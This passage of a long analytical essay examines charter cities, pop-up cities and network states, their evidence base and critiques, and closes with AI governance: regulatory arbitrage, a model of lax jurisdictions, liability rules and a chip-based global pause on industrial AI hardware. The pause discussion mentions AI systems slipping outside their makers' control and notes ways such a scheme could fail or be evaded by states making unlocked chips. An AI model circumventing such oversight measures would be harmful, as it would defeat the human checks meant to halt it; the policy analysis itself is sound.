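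A pop-up is too small to test some of these ideas. Buterin likes a version of liquid democracy from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in which a delegate gains power only with the support of at least 50 to 200 voters. A second-level delegate needs the support of 50 to 200 delegates, there may be a third level, and the people at the top form a parliament. At the lowest thresholds, one second-level delegate needs 50 × 50 = 2,500 voters, and a parliament of 20 such delegates needs 50,000. A pop-up of 200 people could produce at most four first-level delegates and nobody above them, so it could not test the layered structure, which is meant to keep out demagogues.

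Próspera has the legal power to replace regulators with insurers, which no pop-up has, but so far the zone's own insurer is the only one, so there is no competition to observe. Buterin says the experiment is very young and presents it as something to try at a realistic scale before anyone decides whether it works. That is fair, but the scale would have to be very large. If a new system cut serious accidents from 2 per cent of clinics a year to 1 per cent, researchers would need about 2,300 clinic-years of data under each system to detect the difference with their usual degree of confidence. With twenty clinics in the zone, that would take more than a century. A zone could learn sooner whether insurers refuse bad clinics or how fast they pay claims, and Próspera could publish that information now.

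### Shenzhen and what China copied

Advocates of charter cities point to a much larger example in China. In The Point, Venis retells the story he often hears from them, in which China studied Hong Kong, reproduced its commercial freedom in Shenzhen and then did the same along the coast. Romer made much the same case in the 2009 talk that launched charter cities. Buterin, who is sympathetic, thinks people who want zones for growth sometimes focus on Shenzhen too much.

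Shenzhen did meet two difficult conditions. Its rules on foreign investment and private business differed sharply from those in the rest of China, which was still largely a planned economy. The national government that set up the zone also decided what to do with the results, so no private founder had to persuade anyone to act on them. China had four special economic zones by 1983, then added 66 between 1984 and 1991 and another 559 by the end of the 1990s. The officials who ran the zones answered to the state, and their careers depended on the zones' success. The government could also change the terms for any firm that came.

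Shenzhen is a poor comparison, though. The government chose early sites for their location, industry and skilled workers, so some would have grown faster than other places anyway. Shenzhen also tried many policies at once, which makes it hard to tell which ones worked.

Lu, Wang and Zhu (2019), in *Place-Based Policies, Creation, and Agglomeration Economies*, avoided much of this problem by studying a later wave of 663 provincial zones, which China created in 2006 and spread more evenly across the country. They used censuses of every manufacturing firm in 2004 and 2008, and matched firms to villages. They mainly compared 3,963 villages inside the new zones with 55,986 villages outside them in the same counties.

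The method, called difference-in-differences, removes growth that would have happened without a zone. Suppose jobs in a zone village rise from 100 to 162, while jobs in similar villages without a zone rise from 100 to 120. Judging by the other villages, jobs would have grown 20 per cent anyway, so the zone's estimated effect is a 35 per cent increase (162 divided by 120).

Lu and her colleagues found the same figure for employment after two years. Capital investment was 58 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been, output 49 per cent higher, and the number of firms 29 per cent higher. Wages rose much less, by 2.9 per cent. Most of the growth came from new firms, with few gains at firms already there. Because officials had not picked the sites at random, the researchers also compared areas within a kilometre of either side of a zone's boundary. To check whether the zones had merely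 drawn business from nearby areas, they estimated the effect on villages without a zone in counties that had one, and repeated the main comparison without the villages nearest to a zone, up to 20 kilometres away. They found little displacement. They estimated the programme's benefits at $22.6 billion, compared with $7 billion in lost tax.

This is good evidence that Chinese zones attracted investment. It is much weaker evidence for charter cities, because the zones mainly offered lower taxes, cheap land and easier bank loans, and none had private lawmakers or competing regulators. Two years is also a short time. Most of these zones got their land when cities took farmland from villagers at below-market prices. Since the researchers treated tax concessions as the main cost, their total may leave out what the villagers lost.

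*The economic impact of Special Economic Zones* (Wang, 2013), an earlier study by one of the same researchers, found that zones brought foreign investment and raised wages by more than the cost of living, but that zones created later brought smaller benefits. That makes sense if the early zones gained from being the only places where ordinary business was legal. Monteforte and Mustica (2025) combined 851 estimates from 33 studies of how zones in general affect employment. After they corrected for journals' preference for publishing studies that find an effect, the average effect was close to zero. Results varied widely, so some zones do create jobs, but zone status does not reliably do so.

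### Learning the wrong lesson

Even a government that runs its own trials and wants to learn from them can misread the results. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) uses nearly 20,000 official documents to identify 633 policy trials that Chinese ministries had started since 1980. Ministries usually try a policy in a few places and then extend it to the whole country, which officials call going "from point to surface". About 46 per cent of the trials never became national policy, so the government does reject some policies, but it seldom announces a failure and instead just stops extending the trial.

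In about 81 per cent of the trials, the places chosen were richer than those left out, partly because ambitious local politicians wanted to take part. Local governments also spent almost 5 per cent more on the policy area during a trial, and they did not repeat the effort when the policy went national. Beijing does not seem to have allowed for either bias. Policies were more likely to become national if their test sites happened to receive a windfall from land sales during the trial, although the windfall had nothing to do with the policy's merits. When a policy did spread, places that resembled the test sites benefited most. Wang and Yang contrast the tilt towards richer test sites with research on American states, which found a much weaker tilt among the first to adopt policies, and this gives some support to Brandeis.

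Pop-up cities have the same two biases in a stronger form. Their residents are less typical than the population of a rich Chinese prefecture, and judging by Zuzalu's off-season rents and free breakfasts, subsidies seem to have covered far more than 5 per cent of its costs. Pop-ups also have no equivalent of the Chinese ministries to keep a record. Organisers of successful ones write essays, while failed ones leave dead websites, so a reader who relies on the essays will get too favourable a picture.

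Honduras could have played the ministries' role for Próspera. It had a supervising committee and a share of the tax revenue, and it could have published accident rates for clinics inside and outside the zone before deciding what to copy or close. Buterin suggests that a host country should be able to adjust a zone's privileges by moderate amounts, instead of either leaving them alone or abolishing them. This would also help researchers learn from the zone, because they could compare results before and after each adjustment.

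Próspera's staff are promoting their model elsewhere without waiting for results of that kind. They describe the zone as "governance as a service", a legal system they can set up on other land. In Austin in March 2025, chief of staff Trey Goff told Venis that Próspera was among the most experienced groups at writing laws for special economic zones, and that he hoped to have an American bill drafted by the end of the year. He recommended an agreement between states because, he said, the Supreme Court had never overturned one. That permanence appeals to investors, but it would make a failed experiment much harder to end.

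## Whether exit weakens the institutions left behind

A settlement may harm people who never chose to live there. Hirschman's work suggests that the first people to leave an institution are often its best critics. If zones and network states attract such people, the countries they leave may get worse for everyone who stays.

### How many people have left

Exit can weaken the institutions left behind even if few people leave. Suppose a city of 100,000 people has 200 who regularly go to council meetings, sue the city and write to the newspapers, and half of them move away. The city loses half of these critics but only one resident in a thousand, so its tax revenue hardly changes.

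Even so, the settlements are too small to have weakened any country's institutions. Zuzalu drew fewer than 70 people from any one country, and only for two months. Many of them were already digital nomads, who probably did not attend council meetings regularly. Network School and Próspera together account for fewer than 3,000 people, many of whom never moved.

People who join these communities also keep more of their voice than people who leave a school. Parents who move a child to a private school lose most of their say in the old one, but an American who spends two months in Montenegro can still vote, donate and campaign at home. The stronger objections therefore concern influence, since a few rich people can have more of it than thousands of others.

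### Network societies in place of network states

In *We need network societies, not network states*, Divya Siddarth, Glen Weyl and Anne-Marie Slaughter object to the political programme in Srinivasan's book. Siddarth runs the Collective Intelligence Project, Weyl is one of the economists who proposed quadratic funding with Buterin, and Slaughter heads the think tank New America. They agree with Srinivasan that nation states are awkward tools for problems that cross borders, and that many people have given up on changing anything by democratic means. But they think his answer, which they call "exitocracy", would make this worse. Unhappy members would look for another founder instead of arguing with the one they have, while the wealthy lived in private enclaves and public services decayed around them.

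They also point out that the right to leave is unequal. Srinivasan insists that people may leave existing countries, but members of a network state would put assets in escrow when they joined, and the founder could seize them. Leaving could cost members a good part of what they own. This weakens his main defence of founder rule, that unhappy members can leave, though the problem is mostly theoretical so far.

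Siddarth and her co-authors doubt that many people would join. They rule out religious believers, patriots, anyone strongly attached to family or place, anyone who cares a great deal about equality, and anyone too poor to buy in, and conclude that at most 1 per cent of the world's population is left. That figure is a guess. A movement with such narrow appeal will not replace the nation state, but 1 per cent of humanity is about 80 million people, and if they were mostly rich and mobile, they could take a lot of tax revenue with them.

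Their alternative is a "network society", in which people belong to many overlapping communities and none claims all their loyalty. Instead of leaving, members would use new tools to pressure their existing governments. For example, language models could help millions of people find common ground, as smaller systems have done in Taiwan, and matching funds could pay for public goods that neither states nor investors support.

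People around Zuzalu like many of the same tools, including matching funds and pol.is, so the two camps disagree less about methods than about where to use them. The proposal is most convincing where officials are willing to listen, as some were in Taiwan. It offers much less to someone whose government ignores its citizens' consensus.

### Zones as shelters for capital

In *You Don't Need Democracy If You Don't Have People*, Duran interviews Quinn Slobodian, a historian at Boston University whose book *Crack-Up Capitalism* is a history of zones. Slobodian describes a zone as a territory within a nation that has its own laws and some insulation from democratic control. His main example is Hong Kong under British rule, where London appointed the leaders and the financial secretary mattered more than the governor. In the 1970s Milton Friedman and other free-market thinkers came to admire Hong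 Kong because it had escaped the voters and independence movements that were winning welfare and rights elsewhere. Friedman's grandson Patri later founded the Seasteading Institute, which promotes floating communities at sea, and the charter-city fund Pronomos Capital.

A zone can weaken an institution without anyone emigrating. Slobodian points to Canary Wharf, the financial district that Margaret Thatcher's government promoted in east London. The government took power over the area from a left-wing council and gave it to business people, along with a good deal of public money. Residents could stay, but their council no longer made the important decisions.

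A zone can also affect a country that has none. Lynch reports that Peter Thiel wanted more countries because states would then hesitate to raise taxes, for fear of losing capital to rivals. She quotes Slobodian's reply that this threat serves to "blackmail out of existence" what remains of the welfare state in Western Europe and North America.

Suppose ten companies each earn $1 million a year in a country that taxes profits at 25 per cent. A zone abroad charges 10 per cent, and moving there would cost each company 8 per cent of its profits a year. Moving saves money unless the home rate is 18 per cent or lower, so the companies ask for 18 per cent. If the government agrees, its revenue falls from $2.5 million to $1.8 million without any company leaving, so a count of departures would miss the loss.

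Slobodian himself doubts that the new cities add much to this pressure. He says the world already has more than 6,000 zones, most of them in China, and businesses that want to register offshore have plenty of choice. He uses this to explain why so few people move to Próspera. He thinks enormous data centres matter more, because they have hardly any residents who could demand a vote.

The record of the newer projects supports his doubts. Srinivasan's threat to freeze his investments in Malaysia did not save his school. Próspera has had more leverage over Honduras, but that leverage came from a treaty and a lawsuit, not from any threat to move its business elsewhere.

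Zones do not necessarily weaken a government that keeps the power to close them. In Slobodian's account, China's leaders let entrepreneurs experiment in the zones and stepped in when any of them became powerful enough to challenge the Communist Party. This protected the state but did not advance democracy.

### Leaving as a way of taking control

In *Oligarchic sovereignty*, a collection of essays on technology billionaires, Atal, Taggart and colleagues (2025) suspect that the talk of exit is misleading. Maha Rafi Atal argues in the introduction that the billionaires are trying to take over the state's authority and use it for private ends. Many own shares that are hard to dilute, so they keep control of their companies and can pursue political aims even at the expense of profit. She puts their donations to Donald Trump's 2024 campaign at nearly $400 million.

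Another contributor, Alina Utrata, thinks merchants who want to rule territory are nothing new. In the nineteenth century James Brooke, a British citizen, bought the right to rule Sarawak, on Borneo, from the Sultan of Brunei. She thinks the power that comes from running a state's computers is new. According to Utrata, Elon Musk cut off Ukrainian forces' access to his Starlink satellites in 2022 to stop an offensive. In 2025 he led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), whose staff, according to court documents, could alter the code behind the US Treasury's payments. Someone with such access can change policy without persuading a legislature or building a city.

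Musk is the collection's best example, though building a new country was never his main project. The evidence about the settlements is weaker. Atal writes that Praxis "governs enclaves from Nigeria to Honduras", but Praxis has built nothing, and she may have confused it with other projects Pronomos supports.

The contributors also disagree about who controls whom. Jack Taggart and Seth Schindler argue that rivalry with China has made technology companies more dependent on Washington, which offers them contracts and subsidies and can punish them. For example, the Trump administration reprimanded Apple for moving some production to India and Vietnam rather than the United States. On their view the state has enlisted the companies, which does not suggest that their owners have exited.

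### Depending on states that other people maintain

People who leave still use public institutions that others pay for. In *What do I think about network states?*, Buterin quotes the economics writer Noah Smith, writing shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Smith observed that crypto investors who moved to Singapore or Puerto Rico still depended on the institutions of well-run states. He also argued that small havens are safe only while a friendly great power is strong, and that if the United States collapsed, Singapore would soon come under Chinese control and Estonia under Russian control.

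Buterin considered the reply that Vladimir Putin would have had no army to invade with if Russians had been as ready to leave as Smith's investors. But Buterin saw that this argument holds only if people in every country can leave, and a dictatorship can suppress the wish to do so. Militarised societies that demand loyalty might then overrun free societies that have come to treat leaving as the normal way to protect freedom.

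Pop-up cities place little burden on anyone. Buterin points out in *Let a thousand societies bloom* that visitors who come off-season, as Zuzalu's did, pay for food and rent when a resort needs customers and do not overcrowd it. If network states succeeded, the burden would grow, because the millions of citizens Srinivasan hopes for would rely on their hosts' police, hospitals and armies. Defence, which Tiebout left out of his model of people choosing between towns, would be especially tempting to enjoy without paying.

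### Buterin's case for and against exit

In his 2022 review, Buterin argues that exit could be good or bad. It could supplement reform in the United States, which directly helps only the 4 per cent of humanity who live there, by giving people elsewhere somewhere to try better institutions. Existing countries could copy whatever worked, and people would have an alternative if American democracy broke down. But exit could also be a distraction or even a threat, because if everyone's first response to a serious national problem were to move to an enclave, nobody would be left to look after the countries themselves.

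Which description fits depends largely on whether existing states can still improve. Buterin says this is why Srinivasan spends so much of his book arguing that the United States is in irreversible decline. If the democratic order is basically sound, people should strengthen it and have little need for rivals to it.

When people's own government is the danger and protesting at home could send them to prison, they give up little voice by leaving and may gain some. Buterin notes that sanctions often fail and hurt the people they are meant to help, and that invasion is worse, so letting a persecuted group leave together may be the most humane remedy. In a 2024 essay on network sovereignties, he adds that exiles may build up the strength to reform the country they left, and mentions Montelibero, a community that Russian exiles founded in Montenegro.

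But he also saw that exit does not work for many of those who need it most. The Rohingya, a persecuted minority in Myanmar, mostly have no way to enter a rich country, and network states do not change that. His only answer was ordinary political action to relax immigration laws. Exit for the poor therefore depends on voice in another country, where citizens have to win the argument for letting them in. He later suggested that governments grant a vetted community a block of visas, which would avoid some of the paperwork but still need a willing government.

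He proposed two changes to give people more voice in network states. Members would automatically gain more say as a community grows, and perhaps 20 per cent of the votes would go to randomly chosen residents of the host city or country. In Próspera, the second rule would have given people on Roatán real influence, though the company's trustees would have kept their veto.

### Whether zone builders lose interest in taking over governments

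Buterin claims, from his own experience, that people who build communities lose interest in taking over governments, and he calls the two activities "substitutes". If he is right, this reverses the critics' argument, because a country that discourages zones may get more politically ambitious billionaires.

The public record includes several people to check the claim against.

| Person | Settlements and zones | Influence on existing governments |
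|---|---|---|
| Vitalik Buterin | Started Zuzalu | Opposes takeovers |
| Balaji Srinivasan | Founded Network School | Described in 2023 how technology workers could take over San Francisco; later sought agreements with host governments |
| Dryden Brown | Founded Praxis | Offered the project's services to the United States |
| Trey Goff | Chief of staff at Próspera | Lobbies Washington for freedom cities |
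| Mark Lutter | Runs the Charter Cities Institute | Proposes freedom cities to the White House |
| Peter Thiel | Funded the Seasteading Institute and Pronomos | Finances political action committees |
| Elon Musk | Planned Starbase, a company town in Texas | Led DOGE |
| Garry Tan | Spoke at Srinivasan's 2023 conference | Leads a campaign to change San Francisco's politics |

Buterin fits his own rule. Srinivasan may fit it too, because his plan for San Francisco came before the school opened and he has since spent his time on campuses abroad. In the plan, as Lynch describes it, Srinivasan's "gray" tribe of technology workers would buy property district by district and ally with the police. But Srinivasan had published *The Network State* a year earlier, so working on the theory of exit had not ended his interest in takeovers. In the same period he listed "reform in place" and "emigrate" as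 two versions of one programme.

Brown, Goff and Lutter are only partial evidence against Buterin. They want a particular law or piece of land, which is ordinary lobbying and far short of running the country. But their cases show that the more autonomy founders want, the more political influence they need, because a zone needs a legislature to suspend its own laws, whereas a pop-up city needs a lease. Duran says Lutter was proposing a new city in Venezuela within a week of American forces seizing its president, Nicolás Maduro. He adds that Brian Armstrong, the head of the crypto exchange Coinbase, and Palmer Luckey, a founder of the weapons company Anduril, wanted Trump to build one at Guantánamo Bay.

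Thiel and Musk are the clearest counterexamples. Thiel has funded seasteading, charter cities and political campaigns, and none of these seems to have replaced the others. Musk's plans for a company town did not keep him out of federal politics. Running a settlement takes most of a person's time, so Buterin may well be right about the organisers he knows. But a billionaire can finance one with a small part of his money and have plenty left for politics, and billionaires are the people whose takeovers Buterin fears.

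His evidence also has the same selection problem as the surveys of happy residents, because people who spend two months in a pop-up city may never have wanted to run a country.

Tan's campaign, by contrast, is a form of voice. Critics who blame technologists for leaving can hardly also blame them for joining city politics, so their complaint has to be about money and methods. At Srinivasan's conference, Tan recommended building a separate media network before seeking power, and cited Musk's purchase of Twitter as a victory. The organising methods in *The Network State* evidently work for voice as well as exit.

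### Communities that do not try to leave

Some critics of Srinivasan want to keep the online community and drop the claim to land. The best known is Primavera De Filippi, a legal scholar at the French research agency CNRS who commented on a draft of Buterin's 2025 essay. She and others, including Josh Davila, host of the podcast The Blockchain Socialist, first proposed "coordi-nations", voluntary networks of communities that pool resources and live alongside states. She now prefers the name "network nations".

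de Filippi and Beer, in *Reclaiming Sovereignty in the Digital Age*, define these as communities spread over many places that share an identity, pool resources and govern themselves without claiming territory. Members keep their passports and can belong to several at once. The communities would aim at "functional sovereignty", which means running particular things themselves, such as shared housing, a digital network or a solidarity fund. A network nation would need no exemption from anyone's laws.

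The other main difference is ownership. Felix Beer, in GreenPill Podcast's *Pathways to Commons-Based Sovereignty*, wants members to be "co-creators rather than customers". His guest Douglas Rushkoff, a media theorist, recalls that early internet enthusiasts wanted to keep the government out and did not realise that this would let corporations do as they liked. A few companies now own most of the spaces where people meet online. De Filippi concludes that a community seeking freedom now has to escape corporate control as much as state control.

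Under de Filippi and Beer's scheme, members earn influence through work such as programming, research or mutual aid, and the community records that work in credentials that nobody can sell, so a rich member can't buy control. But somebody has to decide what counts as a contribution, and people with young children or two jobs would have less time to make one. Buterin raised another difficulty in 2022, when he compared Srinivasan's book with David de Ugarte's *Phyles*, which describes similar communities without a founder. He wrote that projects modelled on open-source software tend to reward people too little for their work, while cryptocurrency projects give too much to too few people.

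De Filippi expects these communities to rely on voice. In an introductory essay for the European University Institute's Global Governance Programme, she argues that members who pool resources come to depend on one another, so they have good reason to speak up before they leave. This is close to Hirschman's idea of loyalty. Yet she and Beer also promise that members can leave freely, and count this as a check on whoever governs. These two ideas conflict, because members who can leave a housing fund at no cost have little reason to stay and argue, while a fund that is costly to leave starts to resemble the institutions they wanted to avoid.

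In *Building and sustaining new network sovereignties*, Abiri thinks communities that want to last will need stable institutions, a shared story and even some coercion. Schneider reaches a similar view in *Notes on old religion for new network sovereigns*, drawing on the history of monasteries, where monks elect an abbot and then vow to obey him. He would like to see the nation state abolished, but he rejects Srinivasan's model because he expects rich investors to capture any community that raises money by selling tokens.

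Network nations are at an early stage. In *Network Nations*, De Filippi and Beer promise case studies of pilot communities, and the programme for DWeb Camp (2026), a gathering of people who build decentralised websites and networks, invites projects to contribute more. Their existing examples are mostly older groups, such as the volunteers who maintain the Linux operating system, and do not show what would happen if a community took over welfare.

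A solidarity fund could affect the institutions left behind in the same way as a private school. Well-paid members who insured one another against illness and unemployment might lose interest in the public system without ever leaving the country. Schneider's example of the Franciscans points the other way. Francis of Assisi founded a community with its own strict rules but sought the pope's approval for them. His followers remained members of the Church they wanted to change, and eight centuries later a pope took his name.

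## What exit means for the governance of AI

People can escape the faults of a failing school or a badly run city by leaving, but leaving does much less for someone worried about AI. An engineered epidemic, or an AI system outside its makers' control, would reach a campus in Kazakhstan as well as San Francisco. Critics of exit can also argue that every new jurisdiction with its own rules makes such dangers harder for everyone else to control.

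### Who makes the objection

Critics of network states have mostly mentioned AI in passing. Siddarth and colleagues name it once, in a list of cross-border problems that includes climate change and disease. They want communities to coordinate more globally while running more of their own affairs, but they don't explain how this would restrain an AI developer. Atal and colleagues worry about oligarchy, so applying their argument to unsafe AI extends it.

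United Nations University's *AI governance arbitrage* warns that AI developers can move their computation to avoid rules, much as merchants once avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles along the coast in someone else's territory. It adds that uncoordinated rules risk a "regulatory race to the bottom". Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues for international coordination in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He was responding to an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which he read as implying that a slowdown within the United States could make the risk very small. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so it probably requires an international agreement. His argument is about these two great powers and doesn't address small settlements.

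The full objection therefore combines a general critique of exit with an argument about AI that has little to do with exit. To connect the two, critics also need to show that a small settlement could host dangerous AI or help someone else host it.

### Ten jurisdictions

A simple model shows why lax rules can spread even when everybody would be better off without them. Suppose the world has ten jurisdictions of equal size. Each can gain 3 in taxes and jobs by hosting unsafe AI, but doing so causes a total harm of 10, spread equally over all ten.

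If only one of the ten jurisdictions is lax, it gains 3 and bears 1 of the harm, for a net gain of 2, and the other nine lose 1 each. If all ten are lax, each gains 3 and bears 10 of the harm, for a net loss of 7. If all are strict, none gains or loses.

A jurisdiction does better with lax rules whatever the others do. When *k* of the others are lax, a strict jurisdiction gets −*k* and a lax one gets 3 − (*k* + 1) = 2 − *k*, which is always 2 more. If all ten governments act in their own people's interest, each therefore ends up at −7. Moving to a strict jurisdiction doesn't help either. If the other nine are lax, the strict one gets −9 while they each get −6, so it is the worst of the ten places to live. An agreement with a penalty larger than 2 for lax rules would solve the problem, but only a body with authority over all ten could impose it.

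The model also applies to exit, because founders of new societies want to increase the number of jurisdictions. We can examine the effect by keeping the gain at 3 and the harm at 10 while varying the number of equal parts into which the world is divided.

| Jurisdictions | Share of its own harm that each bears | Net gain from being lax |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | −2 |
| 3 | 3.33 | −0.33 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
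| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 2.99 |

When there are three jurisdictions or fewer, each bears enough of the harm it causes to be careful without any agreement, but when there are a thousand, each passes nearly all of that harm on to the others. This assumes that a small jurisdiction can earn as much as a large one from hosting a company, which is plausible for a licence fee but implausible for jobs. It also assumes that all thousand societies could set their own rules on AI, which very few of the places founded so far can do.

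Some harms don't add up in this way. Suppose one lax jurisdiction is enough to cause the whole harm of 100, by letting a company release something nobody can recall. Further lax jurisdictions would then add no harm.

| | Harm adds up | One is enough |
|---|---|---|
| All strict | 0 each | 0 each |
| One lax: result for the lax one | 2 | −7 |
| One lax: result for each of the others | −1 | −10 |
| All lax | −7 each | −7 each |

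In this version no jurisdiction has a reason to relax its rules first, because the only lax jurisdiction loses 7. But if one does, the nine strict ones prevent none of the harm, whereas they would prevent nine-tenths of it if harm added up across jurisdictions. The others then do better by relaxing their rules too, because they suffer the harm either way and would also gain the 3.

The agreement now fails more through disagreement or error than through greed. A jurisdiction that puts the chance of the harm below 30 per cent expects to lose less than 3 and goes ahead. Speakers at Zuzalu's AI summit ranged from certain of doom to not worried at all, so ten governments advised by people like them would very likely include at least one with an estimate that low. Adding jurisdictions also makes a mistake more likely. If each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging the technology safe, the chance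 that at least one does is 40 per cent with ten jurisdictions and 92 per cent with fifty.

A zone's small size matters less here than in the first version if the harm is death, because its founder would die with everyone else. If the harm is financial, a tiny zone pays almost none of it.

Each country's chemicals added to the damage to the ozone layer, so a treaty that most producers obeyed largely solved the problem. Nielsen cites this as a case of a "governance feedback loop", in which a worse threat brings a stronger response. He also worries about "recipes for ruin", technologies that could destroy civilisation and would be trivial to make if people knew how. If such recipes exist, he thinks, d/acc is a good start but leaves the main problem unsolved. Someone could then make such a technology in a garage in a strict jurisdiction, without needing to find a lax one.

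### Which AI activities can move

Frontier training, which produces the most capable models, is very hard to move to a small settlement. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimated in September that the largest operating site, Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts of IT power, excluding cooling. That is roughly the average electricity consumption of 800,000 American homes. A developer moving such a project out of the United States would need another country's grid and its government's enthusiastic help. Network School had a leased hotel and an office, but no such grid or government help.

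Running a public model takes far less hardware than training one. Once a laboratory publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, anyone can copy them. Smaller models run on a good desktop computer and larger ones on a few servers. Adapting a model with extra training costs more, but a small firm can afford it. Because people can do all this anywhere, those who want to misuse a public model gain little from moving. A fraudster with a server in an ordinary apartment is about as hard to find as one in a zone.

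A clinic in Próspera could sell AI medicine, letting an AI system diagnose patients and choose treatments that no regulator has reviewed. The computing is cheap, but the clinic would need legal permission, which most countries don't give and a zone can. Any harm would fall mainly on patients who agreed to the treatment, although their home health systems may have to treat complications later.

| Activity | What it needs | What a zone adds | Who bears most of the harm |
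|---|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | Hundreds of megawatts and a vast number of chips | Permits, if the host state also provides the power | Possibly everyone |
| Running or adapting a public model | One computer or a few servers | Very little | Whoever the user targets |
| Selling AI medicine | A clinic and customers | Legal permission to sell | The patients |

Zones are therefore most useful to businesses whose harms spread least. This is reassuring, but the boundary between the first two rows moves. In *d/acc: one year later*, the follow-up to his original d/acc essay, Buterin (2025) expected that a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do today in about five years. He made a related point about SB-1047, a 2024 Californian bill that would have required safety tests for models costing more than $100 million to train. He didn't share the common fear that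 the bill threatened open-source developers, but objected that the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 had since cost only $6 million to train (excluding earlier experiments) and that newer models were shifting much of the expense from training to use. A rule based on training cost would have missed these models.

### Buterin's reply about scale

In *Let a thousand societies bloom*, Buterin answers people who fear zones. He thinks business and politics are most frightening when they are large, and he calls zones "the opposite of scale". His examples of frightening scale are monopolies, the remaking of whole societies and the reckless building of superintelligent AI. He accepts that anyone will eventually be able to build superintelligence, but he expects the global centres of power to do so "long before everyone else".

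This argument is convincing about who might train a dangerous model in the next few years, since no pop-up city or hub is going to beat companies with gigawatt data centres. It is less convincing about who will refuse to stop. If the large powers agreed to slow down, everyone outside the agreement would start to catch up. Buterin himself estimates that a laptop would take about five years to match the supercomputers that existed when the slowdown began. A slowdown of a year or two would end well before then, but one lasting the many years that Lifland wants might not. Exit therefore matters more to AI governance the longer people expect the rules to last.

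The reply also fits some projects better than others. American freedom cities would sit inside one of the centres of power, with reactors and data centres among their main attractions. In GZERO Media's *Why governments vs big tech is the wrong question*, the political scientist Ian Bremmer argues that AI and other frontier technologies can't grow without state support, so technology leaders who once wanted to escape the state now try to capture it. Julie Cohen's 2025 article *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia*, reviewed in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, makes a similar argument about law. It claims that some technology companies have gone beyond regulatory arbitrage and are moving rule-making into private hands. If Bremmer and Cohen are right, Buterin has correctly located the danger, but companies that rewrite their own country's law have the same goal as those that shop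 for a lenient jurisdiction, and a much better chance of achieving it.

### Making somebody pay

Buterin doesn't rely on smallness alone. In January 2025 he said that the most compelling criticism of his first d/acc essay had come from people working on AI safety. They told him that defensive technology might be enough if superintelligence were fifty years away, but that someone would also have to slow the dangerous work if it were six years away. So he said that if the risk is high and there may be only five years left, he would support legal liability rules and a way of pausing industrial computing worldwide.

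Liability means that people whose actions cause harm have to pay for it. Suppose a fraudster rents an AI agent from an online service that runs a laboratory's model. The agent takes over an unpatched server at a university and uses it to attack a hospital, causing $20 million of damage. Buterin considers four parties that a court might hold responsible in a case like this: the fraudster, the online service, the laboratory and the university.

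- **The user**, here the fraudster, decides what the AI does. Buterin likes this option best as an incentive, because users who have to pay will prefer AI that extends their own thinking and checks back with them often. The obvious trouble is that a fraudster may be penniless or anonymous. Buterin thinks critics exaggerate this, since a developer's ordinary customers do have money and will want products that keep them out of court, but he accepts that somebody with resources must also have a reason to take care.
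- **The deployer**, the online service, is easy to find and can affect how safe the product is.
- **The developer**, the laboratory, is in the same position, though it may have no control over a public model that someone else has altered.
- **The owner of a hijacked device**, the university, left its server open. Making such owners pay is the option closest to d/acc, because everyone who runs computers or biological equipment would then have a reason to secure them.

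He defends charging deployers and developers as a kind of tax on control. A company may build something it can't control, but if it keeps control, it should use part of that control for the public's purposes. He finds this reasonable as a general principle. For dangerous models it seems to reward the wrong behaviour, because a company can reduce its obligations by releasing a model it can no longer recall. Charging device owners is flawed in another way, because a poor clinic with old machines would pay for an attack it couldn't have stopped. Courts could soften this by asking whether the owner had taken reasonable precautions.

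Each version depends on states, because the hospital must be able to summon the defendant and seize property. If the service is registered abroad, a foreign court has to enforce the judgment. A jurisdiction that refuses to enforce such judgments is lax in the model's sense, and deployers would have a reason to register there. The levels of private insurance that zones have chosen are too low to fill the gap. Próspera requires a resident AI developer to carry $20,000 of cover, which is a thousandth of the hospital's loss.

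Buterin admits that liability doesn't cover armed forces, which he considers the most likely cause of a superintelligence catastrophe. Governments usually exempt their militaries, and companies working closely with them, from safety rules. There might also be nobody to sue after a catastrophe on that scale.

### A pause built into the chips

If liability turned out to be too weak, Buterin would add a global "soft pause". It would let the world cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment, to buy time to prepare. The more advanced version would work roughly like this:

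1. Makers of industrial AI hardware build a secure chip into each machine. Laptops and other consumer devices don't have one.
2. Each week, three major international bodies sign a permission to continue. At least one of them has no military ties.
3. A machine keeps running only if it receives all three signatures. The signatures don't name particular machines, so nobody can authorise one without authorising all of them. If necessary, the scheme could also require proofs published on a blockchain.
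4. If an AI system starts to behave in a way that suggests a coming catastrophe, one of the bodies stops signing. Within about a week, industrial AI hardware stops everywhere, including in armies.
5. The bodies start signing again when they think it is safe.

Cutting computing power by 90 per cent would stretch a three-month training run to 30 months, longer than the pause itself. A 99 per cent cut would stretch it to 25 years. Buterin's target leaves some computing untouched so that nobody has to put spy chips in laptops or force small countries to join.

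Requiring all three signatures favours stopping, because a single refusal starts a pause. It also makes accidental shutdowns more likely. If each body has a 1 per cent chance in a year of failing to sign because of a hack, a lost key or a political quarrel, the chance of an unplanned shutdown is about 3 per cent a year. Any of the three could also threaten to withhold its signature to win an unrelated dispute. Requiring only two of the three signatures would reduce both problems, but a pause would then need two bodies to refuse.

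States have to carry out most of the scheme. They would order manufacturers to include the chip, conduct the random inspections, set up the bodies that sign, and decide what to do about hardware already in use. A state that can manufacture advanced chips could leave the scheme and make unlocked ones. A zone can't make its own, and whatever it buys would already have the lock, apart from older machines sold before the rule took effect. The scheme would therefore bind small jurisdictions almost automatically, and its success would depend on agreement among the few countries that make the hardware.

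In 2024, Buterin worried that the system for a global pause would attract people who wanted to ban other technologies. His 2025 design partly addresses this worry, because the bodies can only stop or allow all industrial AI hardware at once, and can't single out a company, a country or a field of research.

### Equal limits or a trusted leader

The all-or-nothing design reflects Buterin's view, which he has defended ever since, that restrictions should apply equally to everyone. He criticises export controls because they assume that "our side" is trustworthy and the other isn't. He also opposes former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to gain a decisive lead in AI and then make China accept limits on its hardware. Buterin thinks this could combine the worst parts of a race and of central control.

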